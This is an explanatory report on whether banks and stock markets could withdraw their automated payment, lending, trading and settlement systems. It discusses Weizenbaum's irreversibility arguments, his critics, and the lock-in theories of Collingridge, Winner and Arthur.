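# Can banks and stock markets withdraw the automated systems they depend on?

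## What is automated in banking and trading, and what withdrawing it would mean

Banks keep accounts, lend money and pass payments to one another, and stock markets match buyers and sellers of company shares. Clerks, loan officers and floor traders once did this work with paper, telephones and their own judgement, but software now does most of it. Some of that software only keeps the books, while some is an automated decision system, which makes or largely settles a decision a person used to make, such as granting a loan or placing an order. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that an institution can no longer remove its computers once it has built them deeply enough into its work. Whether that holds for finance depends a good deal on which software is meant and what "remove" means.

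### A card payment

When someone taps a credit card on a café's terminal to pay $5, two banks take part. The issuer gave the customer the card and keeps the customer's account, and the acquirer handles card payments for the café. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them. The terminal sends the details to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer for approval. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes this route and reports 329 billion payments and cash transactions under Visa's brand in the year to September 2025, or about 901 million a day.

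On the way, the network's software scores the payment for fraud risk. Visa said in 2019 that its models examined more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond. The score goes to the issuer, whose own software checks that the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and the customer has enough credit left. The issuer then approves or declines the payment. This step, called authorization, is the only one the customer sees.

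Visa describes the decision whether to approve a card payment as the issuer's, and the issuing bank is responsible for it. Because issuers answer within seconds (Visa, 2026), the bank's software ordinarily makes the decision by applying rules its staff chose earlier. A person gets involved afterwards, if at all, when the bank flags a payment and contacts the customer.

No money has moved yet. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, describes the remaining steps, based on a briefing by Mastercard officials to analysts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The café's system stores the day's approved payments and sends them to the acquirer in a batch, usually at least once a day. The network sorts the batches from all the acquirers and calculates what each bank owes or is due, which is called clearing. Settlement is the transfer of money that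 follows. The network settles net amounts, so a bank whose cardholders spent $10 million and received $1 million in refunds makes a single payment of $9 million, give or take fees. Most of the dollars move over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire transfer service.

Finally, the issuer's software matches the cleared payment to the earlier approval, releases its hold on the customer's credit line, and posts the $5 to the account. A bank's core banking system is the software that keeps its accounts and posts its transactions. The café receives slightly less than $5 because both banks take a fee.

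### A loan application

A loan also consists of a judgement followed by bookkeeping, though a mortgage usually involves more people than a small personal loan. Typically, the applicant fills in a form on a bank's website. Software confirms the applicant's identity and fetches their file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment. A credit scoring model then uses the form and the file to estimate, as a number, how likely the applicant is to repay.

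The score affects a decision only once the lender attaches a rule to it. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 700, refuses everyone below 600, and sends the applications in between to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file and decides. Software then decides most cases and people decide the rest, and the lender can change the proportion by moving the cut-offs.

The underwriters are also part of the lender's manual fallback, meaning the people, records and procedures that can do a system's work while it is off. A lender that narrows the band between its cut-offs until no applications fall inside it saves on salaries but loses the daily practice that would let it judge applications without the model.

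Once a person or an automated system has approved a loan, the core banking system opens an account for it, pays out the money, and then charges interest and records repayments for years.

### A share order

An investor orders 100 shares through an app run by a broker, a firm that places orders for its customers. The order may be a market order, to buy at the best price on offer, or a limit order, which sets the highest price the investor will pay. The broker's software checks that the investor has the money. An order router then selects where to send the order, since the same share trades on many competing exchanges and other venues. At the chosen venue, a matching engine, the software that holds all the waiting orders, pairs a buyer with a seller by a fixed rule, usually best price first and, among equal prices, earliest order first.

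The seller may well be using a program too. In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or size of orders. A pension fund might use it to split a large purchase into small pieces over a day, to avoid pushing the price up. Market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same share and earn the small difference between the two prices, use it to revise their offers as prices move. They supply much of a market's liquidity, the ease with which others can trade without shifting the price.

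High-frequency trading is the fastest form of algorithmic trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress, says each trade takes microseconds or milliseconds. It adds that high-frequency trading has no universal or legal definition, so anyone who wants to limit it must first decide what counts. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describe the broader use of algorithms in trading as "pervasive", according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*.

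After the match, the investor has a deal but not yet the shares. *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, from the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), describes the remaining steps in the United States, where DTCC's subsidiaries clear and settle share trades. One subsidiary, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, is a clearing house, or central counterparty. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. DTCC's *Key Advances in Clearance and Settlement* explains that the trade should therefore still complete if one side defaults. The clearing house also nets trades, so a broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares of a company and sold 9,000 is due 1,000. Another subsidiary, the Depository Trust Company, holds securities for banks and brokers and moves the 1,000 shares by changing entries in its books, while the brokers' banks pay or receive the cash. US share trades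 now settle one business day after the deal.

On an average day in 2020, DTCC used netting to reduce $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion that firms had to pay.

### Three layers of software

The systems in these examples fall into three layers.

Core banking, clearing and settlement systems keep records and settle transactions, carrying out decisions that people or other programs have already made. They also apply some limits of their own. According to DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing*, the Depository Trust Company's system caps the net sum a participant can owe, so that settlement can finish even if the largest participant fails to pay. The system applies this cap by arithmetic, without judging the particular trade. A clerk could make any single entry in these books, but it would be difficult to make all of them on time and in agreement with everyone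 else's books. The other layers depend on this one, since approving a loan achieves little without an account to pay it from.

Credit scoring and fraud detection systems make decisions or produce scores that largely determine them. Apart from the delays that removing them would cause, they seem to be the easiest layer to take out, because a core banking system can record a loan in the same way whether a model or an underwriter approved it. A loan applicant may accept a day's wait for a decision, but a customer paying at a café will not wait that long for a fraud check.

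Trading algorithms decide what to order and when, and order routers decide where to send the orders, but matching engines execute them by a fixed rule. Much of a fast algorithm's value to its owner comes from being faster than rivals' algorithms, which is not true of bookkeeping systems.

### Four ways of stepping back

People who talk about "switching off" a financial system may mean any of four actions.

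- **Suspension** is switching a system off for minutes, hours or days with the intention of switching it on again. A bank that closes its mobile app for maintenance on a Sunday night has suspended it.
- **Restriction** is a rule, fee or tax that limits an automated system without removing it. The cap on how much a customer can pay with one tap of a card is a restriction.
- **Replacement** is exchanging one automated system for another, so that the work stays automated. A bank does this when it moves its customers' accounts from an old core banking system to a new one.
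- **Withdrawal** is taking a system out of use for good and having its work done by people, done another way, or not done. A small lender that scraps its scoring model and has underwriters read every application has withdrawn the model.

I think a bank that manages one of these is not necessarily partway to the next.

When an automated system is suspended, much of its work is delayed until the system returns. Customers who cannot open a banking app at two in the morning try again at breakfast, which shows that they can tolerate a delay but little about whether they could do without the app. In other cases, another automated system does the work. Visa's annual report describes Smarter Stand-In Processing, a service that uses AI to authorize payments on an issuer's behalf while the issuer's own system is down. A bank could get through an outage with every payment request answered and none reviewed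 by an employee. A suspension is therefore useful evidence about withdrawal only if we know who or what did the work, for how long, and how much of it piled up.

A bad outage is also weak evidence that withdrawal is impossible. A lender that falls into chaos when its loan software crashes might cope well with two years' notice and a budget for hiring underwriters.

Restricting an automated system leaves it running and often relies on it. For example, software enforces the cap on contactless payments. A customer who exceeds the cap typically inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the same banks' computers handle that payment too. A restriction can show that somebody has the authority to limit a system and that its users can manage with less of it. Limits can also be loosened, as contactless limits were worldwide in 2020, according to Visa's timeline of contactless payment.

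Replacing a core banking system, however often a bank does it, shows that the bank can leave a particular supplier or an ageing program, but not that it can run without such a system. The bank normally keeps the old system running until the new one takes over, so clerks never post the entries by hand during the change.

### One firm, a whole market, and today's volume

Whether an automated system can be withdrawn may depend on how many firms withdraw it and which other systems stay in place. The small lender with its underwriters has shown that one firm can withdraw a scoring model. But it still gets its files from an automated credit bureau and pays out its loans through automated payment systems, and impatient applicants can go to a rival that answers in a minute. Its success depends partly on other firms' automation, and doesn't show that every lender could do the same at once, if only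 because they would all need to hire underwriters at the same time.

Firms can sometimes withdraw an automated system together when one firm could not do so alone. A trading firm that gives up its fast algorithms will probably lose money to competitors that keep theirs, but if all of them slowed down together, none would fall behind. The Depository Trust Company settles virtually all share trades from the US exchanges, so a broker can hardly stop using it and go on trading there. Only a decision covering the whole market could remove it.

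Without its automated systems, a market might not be able to handle today's volume at today's speed. If a clerk needed one minute to approve or decline a card payment, Visa's 901 million transactions a day would take about 15 million hours of work, or roughly 1.9 million clerks on eight-hour shifts without a break. Spread evenly over Visa's nearly 14,500 client institutions, that is about 130 clerks each, though the largest banks would need vastly more. Hiring them looks possible but ruinously expensive. Speed is the harder obstacle, because more clerks would shorten the queue, but each customer would still wait a minute at the till for approval.

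DTCC says the Depository Trust Company handles about 1.4 million settlement-related transactions a day, which at a minute each would occupy roughly 2,900 clerks. The number is this low because software has already netted the exchange trades before they reach this stage. The clerks would also all be writing in one set of books that has to balance by the afternoon. High-frequency trading can't be done by hand, because nobody can place an order in a millisecond, so withdrawing the automation would end this kind of trading.

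Banks existed before computers, so banking by hand is possible at some volume. People who disagree about whether finance could withdraw its software may all accept this and differ only over whether fewer, slower payments and trades would count as success.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Outages provide the most direct evidence on suspension, and they show whether a manual fallback works when staff have had no time to prepare. Rules and taxes aimed at automated trading provide evidence on restriction, and they often cover a whole market, whereas an outage may affect only one bank. Software migrations provide evidence on replacement. Their bills show part of the exit cost, which is everything an institution must pay or lose to stop using a system. They don't include the cost of hiring and training people to take over the work, because new software does it instead.

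Withdrawal is harder to observe. Records of how banks and exchanges worked before automation show what people could do on paper at the volumes of the time. Studies of whether staff keep their skills after automation help indicate whether people could do that work again, and how long a suspension could last before the manual fallback failed. Regulators' rules and surveys of firms can cover any of the four actions, but they are not direct evidence of what a firm can do, because rules set out what it must be able to do and surveys record what it believes about its own dependence.

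## Weizenbaum's argument that embedded computers cannot be removed

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote software for one of the first computer systems in American banking, then spent most of his career as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. Many users became convinced that it felt empathy for them, which startled him into becoming a critic of his own field, as Nicholas Carr (2008) recounts in *Eliza's world*. In a 1972 *Science* article and his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that institutions cannot get rid of computers they have come to rely on. He based the article's argument on programs that nobody understands any longer, and in the book he added a second argument based on how many vital parts of an organization depend on the computer, whether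 or not anyone understands it.

### The 1972 argument: programs nobody understands

Some programs rest on a theory that a user can check. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, gives the example of Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. A user who thinks one of its results is wrong must, programming errors aside, be disagreeing with a piece of mathematics. The programs that worried him had no such theory behind them. Governments, the military and managers relied on enormous patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked, such as the systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. His argument about these patchworks runs roughly as follows:

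1. Teams of programmers build such a system over many years, and most of them have left or moved on by the time it comes into use. From then on, no single person or small team understands its inner workings.
2. Anyone who substantially changes a system without understanding it in detail will very probably stop it working altogether.
3. So people cannot substantially change the system, though they can still add to it.
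4. Meanwhile, the people who use the system come to depend on it.
5. Once their dependence passes a certain threshold, they cannot abandon the system.
6. So each generation is likely to hand the system on to the next, larger than before.

To support the claim that nobody understands the system, Weizenbaum cites a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought people might in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. On this reading, the claim is only that nobody understands the system soon enough for that understanding to help. A bank with enough time and money could presumably pay programmers to work through the old code, so the obstacles are cost and delay.

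Weizenbaum (1975), in *Partisan Review*, describes a programmer who keeps patching his own program and finds that every change makes some other part collapse, because the parts fit together almost by chance. An institution has protections that this programmer lacks, such as testing a change on a copy first. Banks also have to alter their software whenever tax or reporting rules change, so the claim that changes break things can hold at most for changes that reach deep into a system. The 1972 article does not report how often such changes fail.

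The argument has a larger gap between its third step and its fifth. People who don't understand a system can't safely alter it, but they don't need to understand it to switch it off. The conclusion that users cannot abandon the system therefore rests almost entirely on their dependence on it.

Not knowing how the system works does make withdrawal harder in one way. Weizenbaum says the patchworks make decisions by "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly". A bank that wants clerks to take over from its software can't write their manual if nobody knows how the software calculates interest on a certain old type of mortgage. But this matters only where people must reproduce the software's results. An underwriter can judge a loan application without knowing the scoring model's formula.

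Weizenbaum's main example is the operating system, the software that manages a computer and runs its other programs. He says no one likes the operating systems of certain large computers, yet people can neither change them much nor do away with them, because too many users depend on them. In practice, though, doing away with an operating system means replacing it with another, since hardly anyone wants to run a large computer without one. The example therefore suggests that users can get stuck with a particular piece of software, but it offers little evidence on whether people could take back the work that computers do. The article doesn't describe any organization that tried to return a computer's work to people and failed.

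### The 1976 argument: computers in the vital parts of an institution

Weizenbaum returns to incomprehensible programs in the ninth chapter of the book, but he makes a separate argument much earlier that doesn't depend on them. It too can be put as numbered steps:

1. A computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's vital parts that nobody can take it out without fatally damaging the whole.
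2. American government, business and industry embraced computers so eagerly after the Second World War that society soon needed them in order to survive.
3. The society that needed them was, by then, one that computers had helped to shape.
4. Introducing computers into some complex human activities may therefore be an irreversible commitment.

Weizenbaum calls the first step "virtually a tautology", meaning a statement that is true because of what its words mean. If "indispensable" describes a part that the whole cannot survive without, then a part whose removal would destroy the whole is indispensable by definition, and no study of banks could show otherwise. Finding out which automated systems are indispensable to banks and stock markets still requires investigation.

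Weizenbaum claims only that the tautology can "reawaken us to the possibility" that introducing computers is sometimes irreversible. This is mostly advice for people who have not yet installed one. It gives a bank that already has computers a reason to ask whether it can still remove them, but doesn't help it answer that question.

The second and third steps are empirical claims that could be false. Establishing the second for a particular bank requires finding out what happens to the bank without its computer. The share of the work that the computer does is a poor guide to whether the bank could manage without it. A scoring model might decide 95% of a lender's applications, yet underwriters could take over the work, given time. A card network's clearing software produces only a few totals for each bank, but no bank can settle without them.

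Weizenbaum argues that postwar society adopted computers without needing them, changed as a result, and then depended on them, but only for its survival "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping". For a bank, that form might include instant card payments, accounts that customers can reach from any branch, and far more transactions than clerks posted by hand. Removing the computers might end that kind of banking but leave a smaller, slower and more local kind possible.

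It also matters whether the "whole" is one bank or all of them. If a single bank closed after abandoning its software, its customers could move their accounts elsewhere, but not if every bank lost its software on the same day.

### "Just in time"

Why would institutions commit themselves to something they couldn't undo? Weizenbaum's answer is that the computer spared them a change they wanted even less.

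People often said that the computer had arrived "just in time" to deal with the speed and scale of postwar life. The book cites a memorandum to the US Navy in which the engineer Jay Forrester argued that, whatever the merits of human judgement, people in an organization could not pass information to one another fast enough for modern air warfare. Weizenbaum agrees that the computer arrived in time, but argues that what it saved was social and political structures that might otherwise have been radically renovated or have tottered. Without it, the military, for instance, could have stopped making decisions about air warfare centrally, or left more of them to smaller units closer to events.

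Weizenbaum also writes that managers who had decided to buy a computer often studied their operations closely to work out what it should do. In many cases they found improvements, some of them radical, that required no computer. They often installed one anyway, for fashion or prestige.

Weizenbaum applied the argument to banks in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*. He said that twenty to twenty-five years earlier, the population was growing quickly and banks could see that customers would write many more checks, so they brought in computers. Without them, the banks might have had to decentralize or organize themselves by region, which he called a "social invention" as opposed to a technical one. He therefore considered the computer a conservative force that kept power where it already was, even though it appeared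 to have revolutionized banking.

This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and Weizenbaum gives no example of a bank that decentralized instead. Decentralizing alone wouldn't have reduced the work much. Suppose a bank's customers write a million checks a day and a clerk can post 1,000. The bank needs 1,000 clerks whether they work in one building or in fifty towns. Regional offices might have found staff more easily, and local checks would have traveled a shorter distance, but the banks would still have needed many more clerks or fewer checks.

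If Weizenbaum is right, however, computers are hard to remove for a reason unrelated to complicated code. By doing the clerks' work, they relieved the pressure that might have led banks to organize themselves differently. A bank that wanted to withdraw its computers today could not simply go back to the decentralized bank of the 1960s that he imagined, because nobody built it or worked out how to run it.

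Weizenbaum had some first-hand knowledge of the technical side. *The Tech* introduced him as the designer of the first computerized banking system, but he said only that he had helped to design it. *Computers and People* (1976), a magazine that reprinted part of his book, describes him as a member of the General Electric team that developed ERMA, a system that kept deposit accounts for the Bank of America. In *Weizenbaum interview May94* (Lee and Cagle, 1994), he said that he joined in about 1956, took charge of the programming, and devised the machine's instruction set, the list of basic operations it could carry out. He said he had very little to do with the equipment that read the characters on checks, and he named a colleague, Jay Levinthal, as the architect of the whole system. This experience makes his claims about large programs more credible, but it is weaker evidence of what the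 bank's managers would have done without one.

When asked in 1985 whether the social effects of ERMA had worried him while he worked on it, Weizenbaum said they had not "in the slightest", because the technical problems were hard and solving them was too much fun. So at least one senior member of the team was not thinking about what the bank might be committing itself to.

Weizenbaum told Lee and Cagle that he had visited the Bank of America about a year earlier and found its check handling barely faster or more accurate than it had been thirty years before. He attributed this to the difficulty of the job, which he thought nobody could yet do much better, though someone who believed that large systems become immune to change might have blamed that instead. People may leave a system alone because they are afraid to change it or because they have nothing better to replace it with.

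### From banks to stock markets

Weizenbaum did not apply this argument to stock trading himself. His examples in the 1972 article are mostly military systems and operating systems, and in the book he argues from air defence and from government and business in general. In the 1994 interview he mentions international finance as one of many subjects in which computers now play some part, but he doesn't build an argument on it.

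Weizenbaum's argument does not automatically extend to stock markets, because a stock market has no single management that installed its computers and could decide to remove them. The code may also be hard to understand for a different reason. A trading firm's programmers may understand their own algorithm completely, but nobody can read all the algorithms it competes with. The market could then be incomprehensible because of the way many well-understood programs interact, even if no programmers had left and no code had been forgotten. Dependence would differ too. A trading firm may depend on its fast algorithm to keep up with rivals, whereas a pension fund needs someone willing to trade with it at a fair price and may not care how fast that trader is.

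### Rosenberg on trust

The 1972 article only loosely connects not understanding a system with depending on it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, tries to strengthen this connection through the idea of trust. People who use a large, complex system can seldom explain or trace what it does, so they must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Since they have the computer to avoid that work, they usually accept the output. Rosenberg argues that they then cross from reliance into unjustified trust. They also lose some control over whatever the system handles, and it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for the results.

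She also argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's booking system may be clear to reservation clerks but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

This distinction weakens the case against removal, though Rosenberg doesn't use it that way. Programmers must understand a core banking system's code to change it, but a bank that wants to withdraw the system must know what it does for customers and other banks. The bank's clerks may know much of that even if they can't read code. Knowledge of the code would still matter wherever it was the only written record of a rule.

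Rosenberg uses "computer system" to mean the people who design, maintain and use the programs as well as the programs themselves. Writing cleaner software therefore solves only part of the problem she describes, because a readable program may still be designed to answer the wrong question. For example, a lender might approve thirty-year mortgages using a simple, well-documented model that predicts whether borrowers will miss a payment in the first year, and reading the code more closely wouldn't reveal the mistake.

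Her choice between redoing the work and accepting the output leaves out the option of checking a sample. A lender whose software makes 10,000 decisions a month could ask underwriters to judge 200 applications without seeing the software's answers. With 2% of the work, the lender would learn how often the underwriters and the software disagree, and the underwriters would get some practice. The sample would probably miss rare mistakes, and it wouldn't give the lender enough staff to take over all 10,000 decisions. Still, the lender's trust in the software would rest on regular checks, unlike the blind trust Rosenberg describes.

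### What the critics answered

Weizenbaum's book immediately started a quarrel with artificial intelligence researchers, but little of it concerned dependence on computers. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, drafted a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) discussed the five main points that McCarthy had found in the book, including that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people and that science has given people a wrong view of the world. The difficulty of removing computers was not among them. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) proposed five questions for a public debate, none of which concerned that difficulty.

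McCarthy says that when somebody puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions and not with rationality. That is a reasonable reply to the 1972 argument if people can find and correct the assumptions, but Weizenbaum's complaint about the patchworks was that nobody could.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), another Stanford computer scientist, grants that programs are often too complex for anyone to understand the basis of their decisions, that managers have handed some of their responsibility to technology, and that computers can have serious and irreversible social consequences. But he thinks much depends on who is in charge, because a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them. He adds that programmers can help by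 writing programs that show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions.

Buchanan had co-written a paper on Dendral, a chemistry program. In his 1972 article, Weizenbaum cites Dendral and Mathlab as programs that rest on explicit theory. The two men may therefore have disagreed more about how many institutions run good programs than about what such programs can do.

His standard in effect requires managers to maintain a manual fallback, at least for individual decisions. On this view, dependence results from bad management, and a well-run bank need never cross Weizenbaum's threshold. But a manager who can override one decision cannot necessarily do without the system. A loan officer who reverses three of the software's refusals in a day still relies on it for all the others. Rosenberg's point about trust also applies, because the officer can only tell that the software was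 wrong by examining the application properly, and has time to do that for only a few.

Buchanan also objects to Weizenbaum's advice that researchers renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He says this would rule out far too much, because almost any research worth applying would have unforeseeable effects. That is a fair criticism of the foreseeability condition, but Weizenbaum also requires the effects to be irreversible, which Buchanan does not address. A bank that tried out a scoring model for a year and kept all its underwriters would be taking an unpredictable step that it could easily reverse.

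In 1969 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that much of the apparent complexity of programs would turn out to be complexity in the environment to which they adapt. Weizenbaum, who quoted the passage in 1972, found this obvious and objected only when Simon extended the idea to human beings.

Neither of them says what this implies for removal. If a bank's software is complicated because tax rules, loan contracts and payment networks are complicated, the bank's clerks will still have to cope with all of those after the software is gone. That would make withdrawal hard even if everyone understood the program perfectly. Removing the software would eliminate some of the complexity, however. Weizenbaum notes that a program's environment includes other computing systems, and clerks with ledgers would no longer need to make one old program exchange data with another. The bank could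 also simplify its own part of the environment, for instance by offering three kinds of account instead of forty.

### Impossible, ruinous or unwanted

When Weizenbaum says people "cannot" abandon a system, he might mean that removing it is impossible, that removing it would be ruinous, or that nobody wants to remove it. His arguments support some of these readings much better than others.

Removing an automated system is almost never strictly impossible, because withdrawal includes leaving the work undone. An exchange could switch off its matching engine tonight. The claim that removal is impossible is serious only when someone specifies what must be preserved, such as today's number of card payments, approved within seconds, at a cost that shops and customers will bear. Clerks would be too slow to meet that standard. But this makes the software necessary only for that level of service,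 and a bank might be able to remove it if its customers accepted less.

The phrase "fatally impairing the whole structure" in the 1976 book suggests that Weizenbaum mainly had ruin in mind. Whether removal would ruin a firm depends on its finances as well as its software. Suppose a scoring model saves a lender $10 million a year in salaries. If the lender makes a profit of $30 million, it could scrap the model, hire underwriters and survive with a profit of $20 million. A lender with the same model and a profit of $8 million would lose $2 million a year if it did the same, and would eventually close unless it raised its prices or cut other costs.

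Some of Weizenbaum's evidence could be explained by people simply not wanting to remove the computer. The claim that "too many people have become dependent" on an operating system could mean that they would go out of business without it, or that they would be annoyed. In either case, nobody removes it. So even if no large bank ever returned to paper ledgers, that alone would not show that returning would ruin a bank.

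The speed of removal also matters, though neither argument accounts for it. A builder can remove a load-bearing wall after propping up the ceiling and putting in a beam. Similarly, a bank could train clerks, close its most complicated products and move one region's customers at a time before switching anything off. Each step would leave the computer less enmeshed in the bank's vital parts, and at some point Weizenbaum's tautology would no longer apply. His conclusion that the commitment is irreversible therefore depends on nobody being able to loosen these ties gradually, which the tautology doesn't establish. He does give reasons to expect difficulty, since he thinks large systems keep growing and that the computer's arrival left other ways of organizing a bank untried.

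Weizenbaum's position in 1976 was less absolute than the phrase "irreversible commitment" suggests. Replying to McCarthy's charge that he idealized primitive life, he wrote that history cannot be reversed, but that people should understand what they lose through their commitment to technology and look for ways to reduce the losses they find too great. In the 1972 article he had already refused to accept that large computer systems were inevitable, and had told computer scientists that the systems' impact was partly up to them. These statements are consistent if people can refuse a system before they depend on it but can do little more than limit the damage afterwards. The article, however, gives no way to measure when that dependence begins, so a bank would have to find out whether it had reached that point by trying to do without a system or by watching what happened when one failed.

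## Theories of lock-in and of the value of keeping a way back

Weizenbaum left open the question of when an institution becomes too dependent on a system to give it up. Other writers of the 1970s and 1980s asked more broadly why technology gets harder to change with time, and what the ability to change one's mind is worth. Their examples include cars, typewriters and wild land, so applying their arguments to a bank takes some care.

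### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can usually change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

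Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is difficult.

Collingridge blamed the difficulty on entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Suppose a lender starts using a credit scoring model. In the first year it could easily drop the model, but few of the loans have had time to go bad, so it has no reason to. Ten years later it has plenty of evidence about the model's mistakes, but its branches have no underwriters, its pricing software uses the score, and the investors who buy its loans ask for the score too. This can happen even if the lender still understands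 how the model works, so entrenchment is closer to Weizenbaum's argument about vital parts than to his argument about incomprehensible code.

Since he thought prediction was hopeless in the early years, Collingridge concentrated on making later changes cheap. He advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, meaning that they would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it would do little damage before they fixed it. Genus and Stirling list related advice of his, such as keeping a range of technical options available, and point out that a system of many small units leaves more choices open than one with a few very large ones. A lender following this advice might install the model in one region first, keep underwriters in the others, and avoid contracts that mention the score.

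Croy objects that all this costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes will surely occur, but they may prove rare or trivial, and then the money spent preparing for them was wasted. A firm in a hurry may reasonably choose the less flexible design. Croy makes the more modest proposal that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

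He also doubts that people usually know as little about a new technology's effects as Collingridge assumes. The effects of electric cars in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of cars in 1908, because people already had so much experience with cars. Similarly, a bank that buys software other banks have run for twenty years can ask them what went wrong. Collingridge's pessimism about prediction seems to fit trading algorithms better, because their effects depend on rival firms' algorithms, which those firms keep changing.

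### Winner's proposal to disconnect things

Advice about early decisions is of little use to a bank that installed its software decades ago. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner had already suggested a method for institutions in that position, which is to disconnect a technology for a time to learn what depends on it.

In the simplest version, a group agrees in advance to give up a technology such as the car, the television or the telephone. Its members expect to feel something like an addict's withdrawal, and they record their habits and discomforts as data. Afterwards they decide whether to use it again, and on what terms. Winner thought reformers could do the same inside a business or public agency by disconnecting crucial links in its systems and studying the results. He expected "some variety of chaos and confusion", but thought it worthwhile if it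 showed what the institution was doing in the first place.

He named the method epistemological Luddism after the English textile workers who smashed machines. It was epistemological because its purpose was to gain knowledge. It did not involve smashing anything, and he ruled out whatever would endanger life or safety. As far as he could tell, nobody had ever practised it, except perhaps the writer Paul Goodman on occasion.

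In this report, the experiment is a planned suspension. A lender could switch off its scoring model at one branch for a month and have underwriters read every application. It would probably discover things its software diagrams don't show, such as a monthly report that breaks without the score, or a rule about self-employed applicants that only one retired manager remembers. If it kept careful notes, it would learn more than from an unexpected crash, when staff are too busy to observe much.

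The experiment would be a poor measure of exit cost, though. It could overstate the cost because, like an outage, it leaves no time to hire and train anyone. It could also understate it, because staff who know the model will return in a month may work late to keep up, which they wouldn't do for years, and the lender's other branches keep their software and can help.

Winner's safety condition would further limit the experiment in payments. Disconnecting a national card network for a week would leave some people unable to buy food or medicine, and not all of them would have agreed to take part. The version of his method that Winner considered most significant, to stop repairing systems as they break down, has the same problem. A bank that let its payment software fail in order to learn from it would be experimenting on customers who had not all agreed to this.

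### Arthur's model of lock-in

A bank might learn from such an experiment that it could manage without a system and still be reluctant to give it up, because part of the system's usefulness comes from everybody else having it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a whole market can get stuck in this way. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it was published, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

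*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out an earlier form of the model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next user, whether because its makers have learned from experience or because users gain from being able to deal with one another.

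Take a user who prefers B by an amount *d*, and let *s* be what each earlier adopter adds to a technology's value. If A has *n*<sub>A</sub> adopters and B has *n*<sub>B</sub>, A's larger following is worth *s*(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) to this user. The user therefore chooses A, despite preferring B, once

*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > *d*/*s*.

With *d* = 10 and *s* = 2, the critical lead is 5. When A is 6 adopters ahead, that lead is worth 12, which outweighs a user's preference of 10 for the alternative. Users who prefer A choose it anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow.

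Until that happens, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, with equal probability. If both groups feel equally strongly and nobody switches on an exact tie, one technology pulls 6 ahead after 36 adopters on average, and each has an even chance of winning. If A's supporters instead prefer it by 30, B needs a lead of more than 15 to win them over, and A wins about 73% of the time. Someone who knew every user's tastes but not their order of arrival could calculate these odds but couldn't predict the winner.

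Arthur concludes that the winner need not be the better technology, and that small taxes or subsidies cannot reverse the result. In the example, once A is 50 adopters ahead, a newcomer who prefers B gives up 90 by choosing B, so a subsidy of 20 would not change the newcomer's choice. A subsidy above 110 would lead even newcomers who prefer A to choose B. Arthur notes that a government would find it hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the leader.

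The result depends on a technology's benefits continuing to grow as more people adopt it. If they level off, two technologies can share the market indefinitely. Differences between users can also keep both in use. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient while the other could handle a wider range of cotton, and mills had access to different grades.

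Arthur's model gives a strong reason to expect lock-in for payments and settlement, but a much weaker one for credit decisions. A card network is more useful to shops when more customers carry the card, and to customers when more shops accept it. A lender's scoring model works about as well whether or not a competing lender has one, apart from what its maker learns by selling it to both.

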